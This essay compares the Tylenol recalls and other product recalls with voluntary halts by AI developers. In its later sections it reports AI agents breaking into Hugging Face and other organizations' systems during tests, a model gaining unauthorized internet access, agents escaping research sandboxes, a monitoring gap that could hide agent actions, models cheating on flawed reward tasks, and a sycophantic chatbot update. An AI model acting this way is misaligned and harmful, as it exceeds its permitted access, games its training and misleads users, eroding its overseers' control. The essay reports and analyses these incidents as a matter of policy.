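With K at $100 million, L and B together at $2.3 billion, and everything else at zero, stopping made financial sense once the chance of further harm passed about 4%. If the announcement instead costs shareholders twelve times the direct cost, as in the average drug recall, D is $1.1 billion and the threshold rises to 1,200 divided by 2,300, or about 52%. A company that cared only about money would then keep selling a product with a 50% chance of hurting someone. This probably overstates D, since some of the loss in a typical recall reflects lawsuits that would have come anyway, but even a D of $300 million would put the threshold at about 17%.

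Donoghue had named Tylenol at a press conference before Johnson and Johnson recalled any bottles, so customers learned very little from the withdrawal, and the company lost almost nothing by revealing the problem. The decision was much easier than it would have been if McNeil's own laboratory had found the cyanide first.

Car recalls offer some evidence that companies think about when to reveal a danger. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame and four colleagues studied 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013. They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. About 73% of the recalls came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with between seven and eight recalls following the first. The first company in a cluster had a fall in share price up to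 67% larger than those that followed, and its loss was larger when the quiet period before its recall was longer.

The most obvious explanation for the clusters is that companies with bad news wait for another company to go first. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021), Notre Dame's own account of the research, connects this to Toyota's unintended acceleration and General Motors' faulty ignition switches, which were associated with 37 and 124 deaths. In both cases the company knew of the defect and hesitated. But clusters could also form without anybody waiting, because carmakers buy parts from the same suppliers, and a recall by one may prompt its rivals' engineers, or the regulator, to look for the same fault elsewhere. The researchers could not rule this out directly because the highway safety agency does not require carmakers to report when they first learned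 of a defect. The FDA does collect that date for drugs and devices, and the researchers want the highway agency to do the same. The 67% is also a relative figure, so the absolute difference may be very small if Stephan is right about the average.

*Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) examined car recalls from 2010 to 2015 and reached a similar conclusion with a different approach. Companies did better by recalling after their competitors, although, according to the abstract, the benefit of further delay diminished. Neither study bears directly on Tylenol, since no other painkiller maker was about to announce a poisoning and Johnson and Johnson had nobody to follow. But both suggest that going first is usually a disadvantage, so the Tylenol withdrawal is a poor guide to what companies do when they can wait.

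Managers also have personal reasons to wait. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), in a review of research on recalls, note that executives may suppress a voluntary recall because it could make them look incompetent and hurt their chances of another job. An executive who recalls a product because his own factory made it badly is admitting a failure. Burke did not have this problem, because nobody thought a poisoner in Chicago reflected badly on his management, and recalling the capsules made him look decisive.

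Press coverage, by contrast, can make voluntary recalls more likely. In *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022) argue that negative news about product safety leads managers to expect more damage to their reputation if they don't act. They define a voluntary recall as one that a company starts without intervention from the safety regulator. The national Tylenol recall would barely meet that definition, because the FDA had already issued a warning.

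### Whether early action pays

None of this shows whether a company that must eventually recall a product does better by doing it early. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) examined this question in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, using recalls from 1996 to 2007 overseen by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods in the United States. Contrary to what the Tylenol story suggests, share prices fell further when companies had responded to complaints proactively than when they had been passive, regardless of the type of company or product.

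The study's explanation is that investors treated quick action as a bad sign. If a company recalls a product before anyone forces it to, investors may conclude that the danger is too serious for it to do anything else. They may often be right, which makes the result hard to interpret, because the companies that act early may be the ones with the worst problems.

A made-up example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose acting early always saves a company 2% of its value, so that a company with a serious defect loses 8% instead of 10%, and one with a minor defect loses 1% instead of 3%. If every company with a serious defect acts early and all the others wait, a researcher will see an average loss of 8% among the early ones and 3% among the late ones. Acting early will seem to cost a company 5% of its value, even though it saves 2%.

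Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing recalls of similar products with similar injuries. But they cannot observe how dangerous managers privately thought a product was, which probably determined how quickly the managers acted. The same problem affects Jarrell and Peltzman's finding that makers lost 12.2% when they took a drug or device off the market, about twice the average. The withdrawn products included the Dalkon Shield and Oraflex, an arthritis drug linked to deaths, so the danger could easily explain the larger losses.

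Other studies have reached different conclusions. Bernon, Bastl and colleagues (2018) examined 296 recalls across several industries and could not confirm that the company's strategy made any difference, although shares rose after some proactive recalls. In research on Chinese companies, passive recalls led to larger losses than proactive ones.

The most useful addition is *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls* (Liu, Shankar and Yun, 2017), which measured both the immediate reaction to 280 car recalls from 2005 to 2015 and the long-term return on a portfolio of the recalling companies' shares. Voluntary recalls did worse at first, as Chen, Ganesan and Liu would have predicted, but better in the long run. The Marketing Science Institute's summary, *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, concludes from this that companies should do the right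 thing.

A well-run company is more likely to find its own defects and report them promptly, and its shares are also likely to do better over several years for reasons unrelated to recalls. This selection effect can make voluntary recalls look worse than they are in the short run and better than they are in the long run. The pattern matches Tylenol's sharp initial fall and later recovery quite well, but it is not strong evidence that the withdrawal caused the recovery.

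Customers may also judge a recall differently from investors. Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals What Companies Should Do to Recover from Product Recalls* describes research on more than 500 toy recalls between 1988 and 2007, which concluded that a swift recall with compensation for buyers could limit the damage to a company and even leave its customers more satisfied. Parents mostly want a dangerous toy replaced quickly, while shareholders are concerned with the cost of replacing it. The two sets of findings are compatible because shares can fall on the day of a generous recall that later helps sales.

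Recovery may not require a good response. Jovanovic, in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, estimates that reputation makes up 8.3% of a company's value. In his model, a recall lowers the company's prices and value, and both then rise steadily until the next defect, so a company recovers by going long enough without another failure. If real customers behave at all like those in the model, part of Tylenol's comeback would have happened under almost any management that kept poisoned capsules off the shelves.

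### Tylenol in 1986

Less than four years later, Johnson & Johnson had to decide again whether to withdraw Tylenol capsules. Diane Elsroth, 23, died in Yonkers, New York, on February 8, 1986, after taking two Extra-Strength capsules containing cyanide from one of the new sealed bottles. When investigators found a second contaminated bottle at another store nearby, the company could no longer treat her death as an isolated case.

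On February 17, 1986, Johnson & Johnson announced that it would stop selling all its nonprescription medicines in capsule form. It offered to replace customers' capsules with caplets, which are solid, capsule-shaped tablets. This cost an estimated $100 million or more, similar to the cost of the 1982 recall.

The public again blamed a poisoner, but the company's position was weaker than in 1982, when it could say that nobody had expected such a crime. By 1986 it had brought back capsules, knowing that a stranger could poison them, and relied on seals meant only to make tampering visible. Elsroth's estate sued the company and the supermarket that sold the bottle, and a federal court ruled for both in 1988.

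Three things made stopping easier this time, and Burke would have needed an unusually strong reason to keep selling the capsules. Caplets were already on sale, so customers who liked capsules had a close substitute and M was small. A second attack had shown that the first was not a freak event, which raised p. Eight states had also banned the capsules.

The decision also makes the 1982 decision look less complete. The company resumed selling the capsules after about ten weeks, when it could have kept to tablets. It had commercial reasons for this, and few people criticized it at the time. Still, a woman died from the capsules three years after their return, which the usual account of 1982 treats as a triumphant ending.

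Shareholders lost heavily again, as Mitchell found, so Burke's handling of the first crisis had not made investors indifferent to the second.

When Johnson & Johnson stopped selling nonprescription capsules, its competitors kept selling theirs. Bristol-Myers gave them up only after Stella Nickell poisoned its Excedrin capsules in June 1986. Johnson & Johnson's halt had protected its own customers, but people who bought other companies' capsules were still at risk.

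### Gerber's refusal

In the month Elsroth died, parents began reporting glass in jars of Gerber baby food. The reports came from many states and involved different foods, and they multiplied as the story spread. Gerber declined to order a national recall.

Gerber did not recall the jars, arguing that nothing connected them. FDA inspectors examined tens of thousands of jars and found no pattern that suggested a factory fault or deliberate tampering. A jar can chip in a truck or on a kitchen counter, and a frightened parent is more likely to look for fragments. Gerber had also recalled some of its juice after similar complaints in 1984, and its executives thought that recall had only spread the alarm.

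Maryland officials were not satisfied and ordered stores to remove Gerber's strained peaches. Gerber sued the state for $150 million. This response was very different from Burke's public manner, and many commentators thought Gerber looked callous, particularly since it made food for babies.

Gerber's decision not to recall its jars was still defensible. The estimated probability that another jar would cause serious harm was low and did not rise as inspectors opened more of them, whereas a recall would have covered a large part of the company's main business. Unlike Johnson and Johnson, Gerber did not have 150 other subsidiaries to absorb the cost. A recall also might not have helped, because the replacement jars would have been glass too and parents would probably have kept finding chips in them. Johnson and Johnson could offer tablets, and later a sealed bottle, that directly addressed the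 fear of tampering.

Gerber refused to withdraw its product during a national scare and remained the largest seller of baby food in the United States, even though many people were comparing it with Tylenol that winter. This does not prove the refusal was wise, since parents had few well-known alternatives and the company might have done better still with a more sympathetic response.

### The hoax against Encaprin

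Procter and Gamble made the opposite choice the following month and lost its Encaprin brand. Encaprin capsules contained coated aspirin granules, which the company sold as easier on the stomach than ordinary aspirin. On March 27, 1986, an anonymous caller to the company's customer line claimed to have put cyanide in Encaprin at Walgreens stores in Chicago and Detroit.

The threat contained obvious errors. Walgreens had no stores in the Detroit area, and the lot number the caller gave did not exist. But Walgreens, Kroger supermarkets and SupeRx drugstores removed Encaprin from all their stores nationwide, and Procter and Gamble recalled it. On April 5 the company announced that it had found no sign of tampering and returned the product to stores. Sales never recovered, and Procter and Gamble dropped the brand that August.

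Nobody blamed Procter and Gamble, which withdrew Encaprin within days on very weak evidence. If a prompt withdrawal and a blameless company were enough to save a brand, Encaprin should have been safer than Tylenol, especially as no one had been hurt.

The recall probably did not cause Encaprin's failure, though. Encaprin went on sale nationally in May 1984, the same month the FDA approved ibuprofen for sale without a prescription, and Advil and Nuprin soon followed. Other aspirin makers cut their prices or brought out stronger versions. Encaprin's customers were also far less loyal than Tylenol's. Many saw little reason to pay extra for it even before the hoax, and once they had stopped buying it for a week or two, they had no particular reason to start again.

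The brand's small size also explains why it was so easy to recall. The big chains had already cleared their shelves, so K and M were low, and Procter and Gamble had a much larger reputation to protect. The company only had to believe there was a small chance the caller was telling the truth. The rule predicts such a quick recall for a marginal product, and the brand's disappearance is unsurprising for the same reason.

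The Gerber and Encaprin cases suggest that a brand's strength before a scare matters more to its survival than whether its owner withdraws the product. Two cases can't establish this, especially since they differ in many other ways, but they do show that withdrawal is neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery.

### Johnson and Johnson's slow recalls

Johnson and Johnson's own later record is the strongest evidence against the idea that it withdrew Tylenol in 1982 because of the kind of company it was. Between 2008 and 2010 its subsidiary McNeil again had trouble with Tylenol and other medicines, and this time McNeil was at fault.

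The Christian Science Monitor's *With Tylenol recall 2010, a corporate icon stumbles* (2010) uses an FDA inspector's report to recount the early part of the story. From May 2008 McNeil received 76 complaints about a musty smell from some of its Tylenol products. It did not test for the cause until September, and then tested only the drugs and packaging, not the factory. More complaints came in April, June and August 2009. The company began a recall in November, and its own investigators then traced the smell to chemically treated wooden pallets used to move empty bottles. It widened the recall in December, but left out other medicines whose packaging came from the same supplier, although people had complained about those too. It added them on January 15, 2010, a week after the FDA's critical report.

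That was twenty months after the first complaints. An FDA spokesman said of the company's initial response, "we repeatedly pressed them." By Burke's account, the FDA had needed persuading in 1982.

In April 2010 FDA inspectors found that production at McNeil's Fort Washington plant, which had made lot MC2880, was "not in control." Some medicines might have contained too much active ingredient, and others tiny foreign particles. On April 30 McNeil recalled 43 liquid medicines for children and infants, including Tylenol, Motrin and Benadryl. The FDA sent McNeil a warning letter the same day, and a company spokeswoman said McNeil had told the agency of its plans before the letter arrived. McNeil also stopped production at the plant. Nobody was known to have died, and the FDA called the chance of serious harm remote, but a House committee opened an investigation within a week.

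The committee's documents showed that McNeil had handled another problem more quietly. In 2008 it learned that some packets of Motrin IB, its brand of ibuprofen, contained tablets that might not dissolve properly. In 2009 it hired contractors to buy the packets from shops, and told them to act like ordinary customers and not mention a recall. The company announced a formal recall that July, after regulators had found out about the purchases.

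In one sense the purchases were as voluntary as anything the company did in 1982, since no official had ordered them and the company paid to remove its own product. They also show why retrieving goods and warning people are separate decisions. The contractors could collect packets still in shops, but customers who already had some at home learned nothing. McNeil was willing to pay K but was trying to avoid D.

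In March 2011 McNeil accepted a court decree that put its Fort Washington plant and two others under close FDA supervision. In 2015 it pleaded guilty to a federal charge over metal particles in its liquid medicines for children and paid $25 million.

Someone who believes in the company's character can fairly reply that the delays reflected a smaller danger than cyanide. Most of the people affected by the musty smell had nausea or similar complaints, and a company with the same values would have moved more slowly than it did when customers were dying. The smaller danger does not explain the secrecy over Motrin, however. If the defect was serious enough to send people around the country to buy up the packets, the company could have told customers about it, and a company that put them first would have done so.

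Another possible reply is that the company had changed. Burke retired in 1989, and a business can lose its habits in twenty years. But in 2009 the Credo still put the people who used the company's products ahead of its stockholders. If the document produced the withdrawal in 1982, it should have had some effect on the Motrin decision as well. If the credit belongs to Burke and the people around him, the case is evidence about a few executives and not much about Johnson and Johnson. In that case, an outsider could not have known from the company's statements that its conduct had changed.

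The circumstances had also changed in ways that would have affected almost any management. In 1982 and 1986 a criminal was to blame, people were dying and the story was national news. In 2008 the fault was McNeil's, the harm was mild and hardly anyone outside the company was paying attention. Burke was in charge both times that Johnson and Johnson acted quickly, and both times the public already knew that Tylenol capsules could kill. His record therefore doesn't show how much his character mattered and how much the publicity did, or what he would have done about a danger that only his company had discovered.

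## What AI developers have halted on their own

AI developers can often discover a danger before anyone else because they train and test new models before customers see them. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, together made at least eleven voluntary halts from April 2025 to November 2026. Few of these took away anything customers already had, and for many the main evidence is the developer's own account.

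### Four things a developer can stop

The first thing a developer can stop is training. Training sets a model's weights, the huge number of numerical settings that its behavior depends on. The model first learns from enormous amounts of text, in pretraining. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the developer gives it tasks and rewards success. Stopping a training run delays a future product, like pausing work on a medicine that is still in the laboratory.

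Developers also use models internally before selling them, having them write software, help with research and attempt difficult tests. Unlike a bottle of capsules in a warehouse, a model in testing can hurt people if it gets internet access, because it can act on other people's computers. Stopping internal use can therefore protect outsiders even when no customer has ever had the model.

A developer can also postpone a planned release. It gives up sales it was expecting, but its customers keep everything they already have.

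Halting an AI model closely resembles the Tylenol withdrawal only when customers already use the model. Withdrawing a model is easier in one way, because it usually runs on computers the developer controls and customers reach it over the internet. The developer can switch it off for everyone at once and has nothing to buy back. But people who depend on the model for their work lose it immediately, without the leftover supply a Tylenol customer might have had at home.

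### Models withdrawn from customers

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, which the company admitted could raise mental health concerns. Complaints spread quickly, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

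OpenAI began removing the GPT-4o update on April 28, three days after releasing it. No authority is known to have ordered the removal, but users, outside experts and former executives had publicly criticized the update. ChatGPT stayed online with an earlier version of GPT-4o, much as Johnson & Johnson had offered customers tablets in place of capsules. The rollback probably cost OpenAI little, since customers still had a product they had been happy with a week before.

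The number of people affected could still have been large. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. Some of them may have acted on the model's bad advice during those three days, but nobody could trace them as easily as a medical examiner could test a capsule for cyanide.

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, for everyone. The suspension resembles the Tylenol withdrawal more closely in scope, but it followed a US government directive. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Mythos 5, a more capable model that selected partners could use without the usual safeguards against hacking. The company received the directive, issued under export control rules, at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access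 to Fable 5* (2026), it had to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

The government ordered the halt, and Anthropic extended it to Americans by switching off both models for everyone. The company had little choice, because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

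Anthropic complied but objected. It believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. It did not think this justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people." This account of the evidence comes from a company arguing against the order, and the government gave no details in its letter. Johnson and Johnson had been in a similar position when it tried to talk Chicago's mayor out of banning every Tylenol product, though it had supported removing the capsules.

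Press reports differ on whether the suspension lasted two weeks or three, but a programmer's weblog reproduces a notice from Anthropic that gives the exact dates (Willison, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and customers got the models back on July 1. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what the company changed in practice. The lost revenue is also unknown, but losing a flagship product three days after launch must have been expensive.

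### OpenAI stops training in August

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task on its own. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

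OpenAI's halt, like the Tylenol withdrawal, came in several steps. The fullest account is the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of doing this, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

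OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company did not restart its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28 and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. Meanwhile, it continued other training and testing on a smaller scale, and customers kept access to its products. When moving work to the more secure systems, it gave priority to research on safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend).

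On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, a model is critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. It slowed Astra's development, tightened monitoring and delayed the release. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the critical threshold, but that the safeguards were now good enough to release it with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

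OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That is fair for the Astra delay, which followed from test results. It is less convincing for the two-week pause, because OpenAI says the pause came after the incident and was a chance to secure its training systems.

No official is known to have asked for either halt. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. This is useful outside evidence, but it covers only Astra's release. OpenAI's own framework also required the delay, so the company had partly made the decision when it adopted those rules.

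OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a dollar figure. Its only figure for the ongoing work of resuming safely was an estimate that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI decided to go ahead with Astra largely because of its own tests. In a simulation based on the July incident, its older model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that behaves well in one test can still behave badly in a situation its developer did not think of. OpenAI had already seen this in July with a different model, designed to work on a problem for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how that model began to fail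 in ways the company's tests had not caught while a small number of staff were using it. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

### OpenAI stops again in September

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again a little over three weeks after restarting its largest run. A research model had gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have, and the company said it had contained the incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, based on a statement from October 23, reports that RL training and internal use of the most advanced models resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

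Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded. The company fixed the weaknesses they found and strengthened its monitoring. It resumed training without giving the models internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, so the pause may also have made outsiders a little safer.

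The exercise also suggests that the August restart came too early. OpenAI resumed its largest run after meeting new security requirements, yet within about a month it was still finding ways out of its research systems. If systems this complicated will always have flaws, and a company can fix only the ones it knows about, then a two-week pause can establish only that training is safer than before.

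OpenAI itself decided when it was ready to resume. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year. On October 22 they reported several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its safeguards for released products, but the two organizations had not verified this.

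### What Anthropic paused before it told anyone

Several of Anthropic's halts in 2026 became public only later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, is the main source for these halts and the only source for most of them.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, and a reward meant to encourage honesty had led it to keep adding disclaimers. Anthropic went back to an earlier version and changed the tasks. This was closer to normal quality control than to a halt, though the discarded work was on a very large system.

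In April it went further and froze all changes to the tasks and rewards it used in reinforcement learning for about a month. It had been producing them faster than its staff could check them, and some let a model earn rewards by cheating. Some training continued, but the freeze gave engineers time to rebuild the checking process. They found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use and removed those tasks until they had fixed them.

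That month Anthropic also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. Nobody outside the company is known to have demanded this. It was probably expensive, since it took about 150 engineers off product work, but the company gave no figure.

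Anthropic believes that this work prevented worse incidents. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that its checks had caught. In simulations, that model would attack other organizations' computers to get a high score, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the claim that bad training tasks can produce a dangerous model. It is weaker evidence that the April freeze prevented worse incidents, because Anthropic had filtered out some bad tasks before then and admits that others got through afterward.

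The freeze did not prevent every incident. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its own records and announced on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during security tests. Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

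Anthropic then paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also stopped riskier reinforcement learning (RL) training on those models for several weeks. By August 31 both sets of tests and most RL had resumed, but some high-risk training was still waiting for review. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reported that the company had not said when outside tests would resume, but Anthropic wrote in its post that they already had.

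Companies run these tests to find out how dangerous a model is. Pausing them protects outsiders from the tests but delays the discovery of other dangers, a drawback the Tylenol withdrawal did not have. A short pause to secure the tests was sensible, but a long one could have made the models less safe.

The essay *Anthropic has some alignment problems* compares Anthropic's training pause with OpenAI's and says that Anthropic's "seems smaller in magnitude." This is probably right, since Anthropic stopped only its riskier RL, while OpenAI stopped RL on all its latest models for release. But neither company published how much computing power it left idle, so outsiders can't compare the pauses properly.

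Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that on August 14 Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Some of its riskier training was almost certainly on hold that day, which makes the timing awkward. Anthropic could pause part of a model's training without thinking the whole model had to stop, but a reader would have concluded that only OpenAI had paused anything. Any shopper could see that Johnson and Johnson had cleared the shelves, but outsiders usually cannot see a halt to training unless the developer tells them.

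### Releases withheld or narrowed

In April 2026, Anthropic said it would not release Mythos to the public because of the model's hacking ability. Two months later it released Fable 5 with what it called strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. The public waited for a safer version of the technology, much as Tylenol's customers waited for a sealed bottle.

In June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, offering it at first only to a small group of approved customers. The request was formal, but there was no known order behind it, so this case falls between the Astra delay and the Fable suspension in how voluntary it was.

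During its second training pause, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to September 28 and attributes it to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI said it needed to balance what the model could do against its unauthorized behavior. The halt did not include existing products. It is unclear how long it lasted or how much it cost, though shelving its next flagship model means a company gives up at least some revenue.

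This is one of the better examples of a company acting on a danger that only it knew about. The researchers who raised the concerns worked for OpenAI, and no customer had used the model. But OpenAI had admitted to a serious breach that summer and was under close public scrutiny. A similar incident after the release would have been much harder to excuse, so fear of embarrassment could have led to the same decision as concern for the public.

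### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that pretraining would start in January instead of November, and that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that it had also postponed full internal use of one new model. Customers kept access to existing models.

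*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." He said the delay was not a response to any incident. The extra time would let Anthropic protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment. The company was moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to this kind of work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

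Only Anthropic can know whether the delay had an undisclosed trigger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes rumors that weekend of a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted. Anthropic was also under pressure from critics. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and more than 100 people had protested outside the company's headquarters on November 19, the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, a much larger demand than a six-week delay.

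Anthropic's response to that demand was modest. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most advanced) to help develop its successors. Amodei himself was proposing a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. A company sure of the danger might have adopted the longer wait immediately, but it would have been the only one delayed.

Amodei wrote that the setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays," but investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion around then, so the rise would be roughly $90 billion.

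The delay probably did not create $90 billion of value. That figure is based on a single opening price, unadjusted for the rest of the market, for a stock that had been trading for less than two weeks and had already moved sharply. Investors were also reacting to other news, including Amodei's proposals for regulation and perhaps the encryption rumors, which suggested that Anthropic's models were even more powerful than people thought. The price is at least some evidence that investors did not expect the six-week delay to do much harm. Johnson & Johnson's shares, by contrast, fell immediately, but its shareholders were also learning that someone had poisoned the company's best-selling product.

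### Which halts came before anyone was harmed

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public record of AI incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) classes the Astra case as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm. The table below sorts all eleven halts similarly, and counts an unauthorized intrusion into an outside organization's computers as harm even if it did no lasting damage.

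| Halt | What stopped | Length | Had harm reached outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A model serving customers | Permanent for that update | Probably, through bad advice |
| Anthropic's RL tasks, April 2026 | Changes to training | About a month | None reported |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Planned public release | Fable 5 followed in June | None reported |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Two models serving customers, after a government order | 18 days until controls ended | None that Anthropic knew of |
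| OpenAI's long-running model, by July 2026 | Internal use | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's latest models, July and August 2026 | Training and some internal use | Two weeks, longer for some runs | Yes, five services |
| Astra, August 2026 | Parts of development and a planned release | At least until September 1 | None reported |
| Anthropic's unreleased models, summer 2026 | Security tests and riskier training | Several weeks, longer for some training | Yes, at least three organizations |
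| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Training and internal use | 11 days | None reported from the trigger |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Planned release | Unclear | None reported |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Start of training and new releases | At least six weeks | None, according to Amodei |

Developers sometimes halted something without an order and before any reported harm, but in every such case the general public did not yet have it. The only models a developer withdrew from customers before it knew of any harm were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew them because of a government order it disagreed with.

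The list includes only two withdrawals from customers, but that does not show that developers are unwilling to make them. Developers test models before release, so they may find the worst problems while a halt is still relatively cheap. The list also depends heavily on what two companies chose to publish. Google, for instance, disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Other developers may have halted models without announcing it, or found a danger and continued.

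The GPT-4o rollback is the closest match to 1982, since OpenAI withdrew a product from the public without being ordered to, after complaints had spread. But OpenAI had a replacement ready and gave up very little. None of the eleven cases shows a developer voluntarily withdrawing a valuable model before it had harmed anyone. Johnson & Johnson also acted after the harm, since all seven victims had taken their capsules before it recalled the first lot.

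## Whether the Tylenol case predicts what AI developers will do

Someone who hopes that AI developers will restrain themselves could argue from the Tylenol case as follows:

1. Johnson & Johnson chose to stop selling a profitable product, at high cost.
2. The market rewarded it.
3. Other companies that stop can expect a similar reward.
4. AI developers are in a similar position.
5. AI developers will therefore stop when danger appears.

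The Tylenol case is not an established comparison for AI, and writers on AI tend to pick other industries. The Los Angeles Times' *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (2026), for instance, used the hypothetical example of Boeing selling tickets for an untested jet with six wings. But AI developers do ask the public to believe something close to what the Tylenol comparison would suggest, that they would voluntarily halt an unsafe product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

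The premises about Johnson & Johnson and the market are only partly true. No federal order forced the withdrawal, but a city ban, an FDA warning and collapsing sales had left the company with much less to lose by the time it acted nationally. Tylenol won back about four-fifths of its market share within a year, but new seals, heavy promotion and loyal customers explain the recovery at least as well as the withdrawal does. Other companies can't count on the same reward, since investors often punish prompt recalls and some brands never recover. Even if all three premises were true, they wouldn't help predict what AI developers will do unless those developers faced roughly the choice that Burke faced.

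### Who is hurt and who is to blame

The harm in 1982 was easy to see, and investigators traced it to Tylenol within a day. Some AI incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, are nearly as clear.

Harm to chatbot users is much harder to establish than the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which a toxicologist can confirm by finding cyanide. *2026, the Year of AI Victims* (Lukaszewski, 2026), by the public relations consultant who called the Tylenol story a fairy tale, describes two wrongful-death suits over teenagers' suicides that were settled near the end of 2025. No test can show whether the teenagers would have lived without the chatbot.

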